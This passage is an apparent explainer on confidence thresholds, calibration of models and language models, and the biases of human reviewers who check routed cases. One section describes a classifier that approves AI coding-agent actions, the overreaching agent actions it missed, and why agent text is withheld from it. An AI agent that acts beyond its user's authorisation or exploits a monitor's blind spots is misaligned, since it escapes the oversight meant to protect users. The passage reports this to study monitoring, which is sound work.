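Confident errors were more common in courses that combined online preparation with classroom teaching, where the models had data only on the online part. Neural networks made more confident errors than random forests, which combine many decision trees, although the two were often about equally accurate. Galici and colleagues doubt that a second model trained to spot these errors would solve the problem, because it would be missing the same information.

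Software that approves actions by AI coding agents is a more recent example. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers an "auto mode" in which a classifier decides whether an agent's command can run without asking the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

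In most of the misses the developers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

The developers also chose to give the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. They withheld the agent's explanations and the output of its tools because either could contain text that sways the decision. As a result, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job or invented its name.

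A later version of the classifier receives more information about its surroundings, such as whether the code will end up somewhere public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that such changes cut the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. In a separate test with 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier missed 11%. Anthropic could calculate these rates only because it had assembled sets of actions already known to be dangerous.

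### Errors in the training labels

Random mistakes in training labels tend to lower a model's confidence, because similar cases then have different labels. But if the mistakes are systematic, so that every case of one kind has the same wrong label, the model can learn the wrong answer with high confidence. That answer will also score as correct on a test set labelled the same way.

*Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours* (Moon, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from radiotherapy. Software outlines the organs that radiation should spare, and a router predicts which outlines, or contours, are safe to pass without human review. The study's labelling rule usually counted a contour as faulty if the radiation dose inside it differed by more than 20% from the dose inside a reference contour. But an empty contour has no dose to compare, so the rule recorded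 no error.

Researchers tested a router on 5,981 contours from 100 patients. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.833, so a randomly chosen faulty contour had an 83.3% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5. The set included 544 unusable contours, 542 of them empty ones the researchers had added on purpose, and the router passed every one. Since these were labeled "no error", the AUC counts their low risk scores as successes.

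The fix was a simple structural check. A contour could pass only if it wasn't empty and the software could calculate all the required measurements. The router's scores and threshold stayed the same.

| Contours | Passed on score alone | Passed with the structural check |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable (544) | 544 | 0 |
| Usable (5,437) | 1,034 | 1,034 |
| Faulty, among the usable (933) | 12 | 12 |
| Share of all contours passed | 26.4% | 17.3% |

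In the validation data, the unusable contours had some of the lowest risk scores, so no threshold could reject them all and still pass any others. Moon and colleagues also compared ways of training the router on another 240 patients. A router trained on all contours passed all 1,297 unusable ones. A router trained only on usable contours passed none of them, but that result depended on how the researchers filled in missing measurements.

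The researchers had planted nearly all the empty contours, so the test does not show how common such failures are. Archived records from the Mayo Clinic suggest they can be frequent. In 1,167 of 3,968 records, the software had produced an empty contour for an organ that was present. Two existing routing models each passed all 1,167, which made up about 76% of everything each model passed.

### How language models produce a confidence score

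A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a probability for each one. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_1$ to $y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. Long answers get low products even when each token is very likely. Twenty tokens at 0.99 each give 0.82, so some scores correct for length.

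A confidence score computed from token probabilities measures how likely the text is, which differs from how likely the answer is to be right. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) finds that, on mathematics questions, overconfidence is especially strong when the score uses only the tokens of the final answer, and that scores using the tokens of the full reasoning better separate right answers from wrong ones. This is probably because the final answer mostly repeats the result of the reasoning, so its probability can be close to 1 even if an earlier step was wrong.

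Many commercial models do not reveal their token probabilities, so developers often ask the model to state a percentage instead. Stated confidence tends to bunch at a few values, as it did in Chatrath and colleagues' tests. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a mixture of the two approaches for models whose token probabilities are available. The model begins to write a confidence of "0.", and the software reads the probability of each possible next digit $d$:

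$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If the probability is 0.6 for a 9, 0.3 for an 8 and 0.1 for a 5, then $c$ is 0.88. Two answers can therefore get different scores even if the model would state the same number for both.

Agreement among repeated answers, the third approach, works without access to the model's probabilities but multiplies the cost of each case.

The three kinds of score aren't interchangeable. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse. Earlier studies disagree about which kind of score works best, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the best one can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are the same. An operator who switches from one kind of score to another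 therefore needs a new threshold.

### Calibration of current language models

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested one leading model from each of six companies on 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. Each model searched the folder with software tools, answered every question three times and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held irrelevant ones. The table shows the answers that two of the models gave with a confidence of 90 or more.

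| Model | Folder | Answers at 90 or more | Average stated confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant documents only | 123 of 123 | 98.5 | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All documents | 118 of 123 | 98.4 | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant documents only | 97 of 123 | 94.5 | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | All documents | 81 of 118 | 93.5 | 88.9% |

With only the relevant documents, a threshold of 90 would have automated all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, including 21 wrong ones. For Fable 5, it would have automated 97 answers, 5 of them wrong, and sent people the other 26, which contained 8 errors. Fable 5 was close to calibrated with only the relevant documents but overconfident by about 5 points with the full folder.

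Across all six models, 72% of wrong answers in the full folder had a stated confidence of at least 80. Sánchez later found that the grading software had rejected some correct answers because of details such as date formats. With provisional corrections, the share fell to about 50%. This grading error probably also makes the models in the table look somewhat less accurate than they were.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some questions were unanswerable in practice, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, so a well-calibrated model should state about 25% for a guess among four options. The researchers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. A wrong answer at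 95% adds about 0.90 to the sum, and a wrong answer at 25% adds only 0.06.

Five of the 15 models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing every answer and always stating 25% confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. Results also depend heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did well here, but no threshold for it met the target in Chatrath and colleagues' tests.

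Models can be far more overconfident about very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed unsuitable problems, leaving 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, and its confidence in a finished answer may differ.

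The forecasts were still useful for ranking. The model settled about 5% of the problems it gave a 50–59% chance, 18% of those it gave 70–79%, and three of the eight it gave 80–89%. A randomly chosen success had a 71% chance of a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. So a score can be far too high as a probability and still help people decide which cases to handle first. But to set a threshold, an operator needs to know how accurate the answers above it are.

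### The same wrong answer on every attempt

Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals an error only if its answers vary. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.99 on each attempt, the chance that all 15 attempts give that answer is $0.99^{15}$, or 86%. A confidence score based on agreement would then be 100% for the wrong answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested nine versions of the Qwen and Llama models for self-consistent errors, which they defined as wrong answers whose meaning stayed the same in all 15 further random attempts. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

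The researchers then tested methods for detecting errors on two versions of Qwen, one of Llama and one of Mistral. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies, had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between attempts. On self-consistent errors its AUC was 0.36 to 0.54, which is no better than guessing. A small classifier trained on a model's internal activations also did worse on self-consistent errors, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on the others.

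*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three models on questions about financial reports and had each model attempt every question eight more times to measure agreement. Qwen3-8B was unanimous on 82% of its answers, and nearly a quarter of those were wrong, which is 19% of all its answers. Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate overall (60.1% compared with 69.9%), but only 5% of its answers were unanimous and wrong. An operator who automated unanimous answers would therefore get more confident errors from the more accurate model. On a second set of financial questions, 4% to 7% of answers were unanimous and wrong for all three models.

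Combining agreement with token probabilities doesn't necessarily help. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), more than 68% of the confident errors examined persisted across ten further attempts. Among answers with a token probability of at least 0.95, agreement separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.535 in one model and 0.516 in another. A measure of how the model spread the remaining probability over other tokens did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but the signal was still weak.

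Most of these models are small. There is less evidence on the largest ones, but *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) finds that, among the leading models it tested, agreement was least reliable as a score for the most consistent one. That model was more confident than the others but no more accurate.

Researchers do not know exactly why models repeat their errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause could be common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later stages of training. If the training data were the main cause, different models should often make the same mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Llama-3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* found that GPT and some Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

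### When a threshold reduces errors

Sending uncertain cases to people makes sense only if the remaining cases are more accurate. Doku gives the exact condition for this to hold at every threshold. For any two scores $a < b$,

$$\text{accuracy}(a \le s < b) \;\le\; \text{accuracy}(s \ge b)$$

When an operator raises the threshold from $a$ to $b$, the cases with scores between $a$ and $b$ go to people. If the model is less accurate on those cases than on the ones above $b$, removing them raises its accuracy on the remaining cases. If it is more accurate on them, removing them lowers that accuracy. Doku calls a range of scores where removing cases lowers accuracy an inversion zone.

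A stricter condition, rank alignment, requires that of any two cases, the one with the higher score is at least as likely to be right. It guarantees that there are no inversion zones. A model with no inversion zones can still lack rank alignment, because an average can hide a few misplaced cases.

The film ratings violate the first condition when the model predicts later ratings, because the error rises once Doku drops more than 10% of the predictions. The hospital records, by contrast, showed no inversion. A model assigned 10,000 hospital stays to types of care, and its accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five score bands to 94% in the highest. Doku recommends checking both conditions on labelled data before using a threshold. Once the threshold is in use, reviewed cases can reveal inversions only below it.

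A system can satisfy both conditions and still have a blind spot. In world B, the model is right on 94% of cases with scores from 0.90 to 0.95 and on 97% of the 27,000 stationery purchases. If the remaining 33,000 automated cases all score above 0.97, the model is right on about 98.8% of them. Accuracy rises with the score, so each increase in the threshold reduces the error rate among automated cases. The model is still wrong on 80% of the branch's purchases, which the conditions don't detect because they compare cases only by the information available to the model.

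Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, point out that a threshold on its own guarantees nothing about the error rate. Their method starts with a labelled sample and a fixed list of candidate thresholds. For each candidate, it counts the errors among the $n$ answers that the system would automate and computes an upper limit on the true error rate. One version of the limit is

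$$\text{observed error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $K$ is the number of candidates and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong. The operator picks the candidate that automates the most answers while keeping the limit below a target. With ten candidates, a 5% chance of being wrong and 10 errors in 1,000 automated answers, the observed rate is 1% and the limit is 6.1%. Dong and Shinnou also give a more exact formula, which usually produces a lower limit for small samples.

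The guarantee requires the labelled sample to come from the same distribution as the cases in use, so drift can invalidate it. It also covers only the average over all automated answers. World B has an error rate of 3%, so with a large enough sample its threshold would meet a 4% target, and the system would keep automating the branch's purchases.

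## How routing affects the labels reviewers give

In the invented example so far, reviewers are always right. Real reviewers make mistakes, and routing affects how many. Reviewers often see the system's answer before they form their own, they know the system was unsure about the case, and the system's answers are wrong much more often in their queue than among automated cases.

Suppose reviewers accept a wrong answer 30% of the time when the system shows it to them, and never overturn a right one. The 3,000 overturns in the monthly log are then only 70% of the wrong answers in the queue, and the true number is

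$$\frac{3{,}000}{1 - 0.3} \approx 4{,}290$$

Reviewers approved the other 1,290 or so, and each of those cases now has a wrong label. The error rate in the queue is about 21%, not 15%.

| Share of wrong answers that reviewers accept | Recorded overturns | Wrong answers in the queue | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 3,330 | 330 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 4,290 | 1,290 |
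| 50% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 |

The log is the same in every row. In world A, which has 400 confident errors, reviewers have approved about three-quarters of the wrong answers that reach customers when the acceptance rate is 30%.

Reviewers' mistakes also distort estimates of the error rate in automated cases. In the example, the reviewed cases looked perfectly calibrated, and a straight line through them predicted a 3% error rate above the threshold. If reviewers missed 30% of the errors in both bands, the same method with correct labels would have predicted 4.3%.

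An acceptance rate of 30% may be optimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

### Seeing the system's answer first

Anchoring is the pull of a first suggestion on later judgment, and automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured automation bias in 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

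| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. The experiment compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap in accuracy may come from right suggestions helping. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the researchers simulated the AI system. Its 30% error rate would be high for a screening tool, but the rate could easily be that high in a queue of cases where a system has low confidence.

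AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment in which ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The 60 cases included 14 cancers that the tool missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool, and eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations. The readers were probably experienced, since *Automation bias in action*, a conference abstract from the same team (Taib, Partridge and colleagues), reports on ten readers from Britain's national screening programme with a median of 14 years' experience.

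Readers did better with the tool on healthy exams that it wrongly marked as suspicious, giving the right verdict 39% of the time with it and 21% without it. So they could dismiss a wrong warning more easily than they could find a cancer the tool had missed.

Experienced people seem less likely to be misled by AI errors, but how much less depends on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for bulging arteries. When the AI wrongly marked one, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings with or without AI.

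Similar effects appear when people label text. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations with themes. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. These groups chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed tags when they couldn't see its proposals, and 81% to 87% when they could.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 using each set of tags as the correct answers. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added tags, was 0.47 against the unassisted tags and 0.79 against the assisted ones, even though GPT-4's answers hadn't changed. The task was subjective, so some people may have adopted a reasonable alternative rather than a mistake, but an operator who measured accuracy from reviewed cases would see the same improvement either way. *The LLM Effect* (2024)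 found that expert annotators' agreement with a language model also rose, from 43.9% to 71.5%, when they saw its suggestions.

The effort of making a correction also affects the labels reviewers give. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that they believed an AI system had extracted from company reports. People who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong ones. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people sceptical of AI caught more errors. Many review screens similarly let a reviewer confirm an account with one click but require them to look up the right one to correct it.

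### How often errors appear in the queue

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images that contained a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar effect among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists. With these added, about 1% of exams showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 exams in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in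 the clinic. The settings differed in other ways, but low motivation is unlikely to explain the clinic misses because the radiologists believed those patients were real.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. The effect was larger in experiments that told people after each answer whether they were right. Reviewers in a routed queue seldom find out, so laboratory figures may overstate how often they miss targets. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which suggests some publication bias.

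Routing concentrates errors in the cases people see, which should make reviewers more likely to label a case as an error. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists reread 758 mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. In the original screening, radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and cleared 98% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists recalled 81% and cleared 67%. These radiologists weren't told the share of cancers, but the researchers think they gradually noticed it. They were also different people from the original radiologists and worked without earlier images, so the mix of cases may not explain the whole difference.

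Routing can also leave the mix of cases reviewers see almost unchanged. In comments reported by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Wolfe pointed out that if about 0.4% of screened women have cancer, removing half the exams from the queue raises the rate in the remaining exams to only 0.8%.

In world B, about 21% of the answers in the queue are wrong, compared with 3% of the automated ones. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors in the queue would therefore probably catch a smaller share in a random audit, where people review automated cases chosen by chance with known probabilities. An operator who assumed a 70% catch rate in both places would underestimate how many confident errors there are.

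The same effect can exaggerate a model's progress. Suppose an update cuts the wrong answers in the queue from 4,290 to 2,000, and reviewers catch 50% of them instead of 70% because they now see errors less often. Recorded overturns fall by 67%, from about 3,000 to 1,000, while wrong answers fall by only 53%.

### When reviewers also supply the training labels

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, studied systems that have no outside source of correct answers. In their "closed" pipeline, the experts who take over uncertain cases also supply the labels from which the system learns. The system treats the result of a weighted vote among the experts and the classifier as correct, then gives more weight to those who agreed with it and less to those who didn't.

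Keswani and colleagues analyze a theoretical setting with two groups of cases, where each expert is always right on one group and right half the time on the other. If 75% of experts are weak on the first group, an expert chosen at random is right on 62.5% of the first group's cases and 87.5% of the second's. They prove that training from a random starting point does not shrink this 25-point gap. Errors that most experts share become the recorded answers, so training can reduce the weight given to an expert who was right but disagreed.

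They propose starting with some outside knowledge of which experts suit which cases. For content moderation, that could be whether a moderator writes in the dialect of the post, or how well each moderator does on a few posts with known labels.

The first test used 2,000 artificial data points in two clusters and two simulated experts. Each expert was always right on one cluster and right 20% of the time on the other. When the system started with a weight of 0.6 on the better expert for each cluster and 0.4 on the other expert, it reached 92% accuracy in one run. With equal starting weights, it reached about 60%.

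The second test used 25,000 Twitter posts and 40 simulated moderators, most of them better at standard English than at African-American English. Knowing two suitable moderators for each dialect raised accuracy from 79%, for a randomly chosen panel, to 82%. This gain is small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 6 points. Accuracy was lower on standard English posts than on the others, which is hard to explain given the moderators' simulated skills.

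The experts in both tests were simulated, so the results show how errors spread through such a system but not how often real reviewers make them. The simulated experts also answered without seeing the classifier's answer. In a real queue, anchoring on that answer would add the system's own mistakes to the labels. In the invented example, about 1,290 labels a month would repeat the system's wrong answers, and retraining on them would reinforce those mistakes.

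### Hiding the system's answer

Operators can reduce anchoring by having reviewers answer before they see the system's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a text-labelling project that works this way. The annotators' labels were usually right, but for most categories they found only about half of the examples. The language model found some that they had overlooked, so showing its answer afterwards as a check can still be useful. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend that people who audit an AI system's verdicts on medical text work without seeing them.

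Hiding an AI system's assessments from reviewers can slow them down and cause false alarms. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, radiologists read the same exams with and without the assessments. With the assessments, they recalled 75% of the women with cancer, down from 81%, but cleared 86% of the healthy women, up from 67%. Reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. Schroeder and colleagues, by contrast, found that suggestions saved no time.

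An operator could limit the extra review time by hiding the system's answer for only a random tenth of the queue. At 20 cases an hour, those 2,000 cases would normally take 100 hours, and a 60% increase in review time would add 60 hours. If reviewers disagreed with the system on about 21% of the cases with hidden answers but overturned 15% of the others, anchoring would be a likely reason for the difference. Some disagreements would be the reviewers' own mistakes, so a second person would have to check them.

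### Double review

A second reviewer helps most if they make different mistakes from the first. If each independently catches 70% of errors and the operator investigates every case that either one flags, together they catch 91%, or about 3,900 of the 4,290 errors. The second review doubles the time the queue takes, from 1,000 to 2,000 hours a month.

Two independent reviews also give an estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose each reviewer finds 3,000 errors and 2,100 of them are the same. The second reviewer catches 70% of the errors the first one found, which suggests that the second reviewer catches 70% of all errors and that the total is 3,000/0.7, or about 4,290.

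This calculation is unreliable when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If both reviewers found the same 2,700 errors, the estimate would be 3,330, however many errors both had missed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier research in which two searchers tended to miss the same rare targets. Showing both reviewers the system's answer is likely to make this worse. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's tags when working unaided, but 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance. Agreement between reviewers can therefore rise without their labels becoming more accurate.

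Adding more people can even increase the number of missed cases. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, individuals missed an average of 51.1% of those images. A majority vote of seven people missed more, because a vote amplifies whichever answer most people give.

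### Cases with known answers

The third remedy is to mix in cases whose answers the operator already knows. The operator can use these cases to make errors more common in the queue, which can change how reviewers behave, or only to measure how many errors reviewers miss.

The evidence that adding images with a target improves reviewers' judgment is mixed. Chen and Howe compared double review with a single review that included many extra images containing a target, at the same total workload. The extra images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing gain in their ability to tell images with a target from those without. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

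Epping and colleagues also used known answers to correct labels. They ran a field experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling app, where a third of the images had known answers and people received feedback on those images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the other images. When the share among the known images was 50% instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

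In another version, people estimated the probability that each image showed a cancerous cell, and the researchers used the known images to adjust each person's estimates and then the group's. With the 20% feedback, groups of nine missed about 9% of cancerous cells after this adjustment, with about 3% false alarms. Groups of nine that voted yes or no missed 28%, and image models trained on those votes missed 24%.

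If known cases made up a third of everything reviewers saw, the invented system would need 10,000 extra reviews a month, which would take 500 hours. Measuring the miss rate takes far fewer reviews. Reviewing 500 known wrong answers would take 25 hours, and a measured miss rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. An operator could then use the miss rate to adjust an audit estimate for reviewers' mistakes.

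The known errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, though. Past overturns are the easiest source, but a reviewer has already caught those errors. Reviewers would probably catch them more often than errors nobody noticed, so the measured miss rate would be too low.

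## Retraining and threshold changes based on reviewed cases

Organisations also use reviewers' decisions to adjust the system itself. A team may move the threshold after seeing how often reviewers overturn the model, or train the next version of the model on their labels. Either change affects which cases people see next, and so which labels the team has for its next change. The examples below assume that reviewers are always right, unless an example includes a different accuracy figure.

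### Lowering the threshold

Suppose 5,000 cases in the invented system's queue have scores from 0.85 to 0.90 (the calibration curve used a different split of the queue), and reviewers overturn the model's answer in 8% of them. The team is willing to do up to ten reviews to prevent one wrong answer, so it accepts an error rate of up to 10% and lowers the threshold to 0.85.

This decision is sound by the team's rule. The 5,000 reviews caught 400 errors, and the rule justifies only 4,000 reviews to catch that many. The change saves 250 hours a month.

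| Quantity | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Errors caught | 3,000 | 2,600 |
| Overturn rate | 15% | 17.3% |
| Errors caught per hour of review | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Confident errors, world A | 400 | 800 |
| Confident errors, world B | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| Share of errors caught, world A | 88% | 76% |
| Share of errors caught, world B | 56% | 48% |

The overturn rate rises because the cases that left the queue had a lower error rate than the ones that stayed. Removing any band with a below-average overturn rate has this effect, however many errors the band contains. Reviewers now find more errors per hour, which a manager could reasonably describe as better targeting. But they also catch a smaller share of all the model's errors, and the log doesn't contain that figure.

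The 8% may be an underestimate. If reviewers accept 30% of the wrong answers they see, the true error rate in the band is 8%/0.7, or 11.4%, which is above the team's tolerance. The change would then release about 570 errors a month instead of 400.

The team also can't check the decision later, because it stops getting labels from the band once the decision takes effect. If the error rate in the band doubles to 16% the next spring, the review log will look the same. The team still gets labels from just below the threshold, which can show that the threshold could go lower, but none from just above, which could show that it should go back up. A team that relies only on this evidence will therefore tend to lower the threshold over time.

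### Retraining on reviewed cases

Retraining affects the queue more gradually. People label the 20,000 cases below the threshold, the team adds them to the training data, and the retrained model scores the next month's cases. Some kinds of cases that used to score 0.85 now score 0.93, so they leave the queue and stop producing labels. Each round of retraining adds more cases that an earlier version of the model scored below the threshold.

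Retraining on reviewed cases does no harm if two conditions hold. First, the choice of cases for review must depend only on recorded facts that the model also uses, as it does when a threshold on the model's own score decides which cases are reviewed. The mix of cases in the training data then differs from the mix the system receives, but the chance of each answer for a given case is the same in both, which statisticians call covariate shift. Second, the model must be "well specified", meaning that the true relationship between the facts and the answer is among the formulas that training can choose from.

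When both conditions hold, ordinary training on the selected cases is as good as any method can be, up to a constant factor, as Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove. Up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, the model's extra loss compared with the best possible model is at most

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

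where $n$ is the number of labels, and the matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ measure how much a typical case reveals about the model's parameters in the training data and in use. If reviewed cases reveal little about a parameter that matters for automated ones, the numerator is large and the team needs more labels. With enough of them the model still becomes accurate everywhere, including on kinds of case that are very rare in the training data.

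The simple fraud model described earlier was fitted to accounts up to three years old. Labels from these accounts are enough to fit the model for older ones too if its formula holds at every age. But if thieves prefer old accounts, the formula is wrong for those accounts, and no number of labels from young accounts will reveal the error.

The usual remedy for a badly specified model is to give more weight to training cases that resemble the missing ones, a correction that is unnecessary if the model is well specified. Ge and colleagues show that weighting can be the best choice for a badly specified model if the weights have an upper limit. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) reviews earlier work that reached a similar conclusion. But when a threshold determines which cases people review, there are no reviewed cases above it to weight, so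 the correction can't be used.

Ge and colleagues argue, plausibly, that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified. But their guarantee applies only once the number of labels exceeds a level that grows with the number of parameters, and it assumes that the training data have one best fit. Large neural networks can usually fit the same data in many ways, and those fits may give different predictions for cases above the threshold.

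The first condition can also fail when people escalate cases based on information the model doesn't have. Suppose staff hear complaints from the branch in world B that buys stationery to resell. They escalate 200 of its purchases, and reviewers move 160 of them to inventory. If the team retrains only on recent reviewed cases, these are the model's only labels for that kind of purchase, and it has no data on which branch made each one. It learns that 80% of such purchases belong in inventory and proposes inventory for all 27,000, although 26,200 belong in office supplies. This mistake is at least easy to notice, because the purchases now score about 0.80 and all go to reviewers, who overturn nearly every one.

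Teams also can't update a deployed system with the standard methods for learning to defer, which train a system to choose which cases to hand over to people. These methods need a human decision on every training case, but people review only some of the cases a deployed system handles. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) discusses online shops where fraud analysts see perhaps 5% of purchases, chosen because they are hard.

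### The argument for labelling uncertain cases

Much research supports training on the cases a model finds hard. In active learning, the learning algorithm chooses which cases people label. Suppose a million payments are sorted by risk, and every payment above some unknown cut-off is fraudulent. An investigator can find that cut-off with 20 labels by checking the middle payment, then the middle of the half that must contain the cut-off, and so on. A thousand labels chosen at random would only narrow it to a stretch of about two thousand payments.

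*Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) cites proofs of savings on this scale but calls the examples "highly specific". Savings on real data are smaller. *MCAL* (2020), which combines labels from people and a classifier, attributes cost savings of 20% to 32% to active learning on two image datasets.

Training on the distorted mix of cases can even help. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) devised weights that remove the distortion and compared training with and without them. The weights improved a linear regression, but an image-recognition neural network with about 80,000 parameters did no better with them, or slightly worse. Farquhar and colleagues think two biases partly cancelled out. A flexible model fits its training data more closely than new data, which makes its training error too low, while the hard cases that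 active learning selects push that error up.

That explanation may be incomplete. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, using networks that overfit little. Those networks should have benefited from the weights but didn't.

Active learning can settle on the wrong model. Dasgupta and Hsu give an example in which cases lie along a line and the learner must choose one cut-off, classifying everything above it as positive.

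| Position on the line | Share of cases | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 45% | Negative |
| Centre left | 5% | Positive |
| Centre right | 5% | Negative in the left half, positive in the right half |
| Far right | 45% | Positive |

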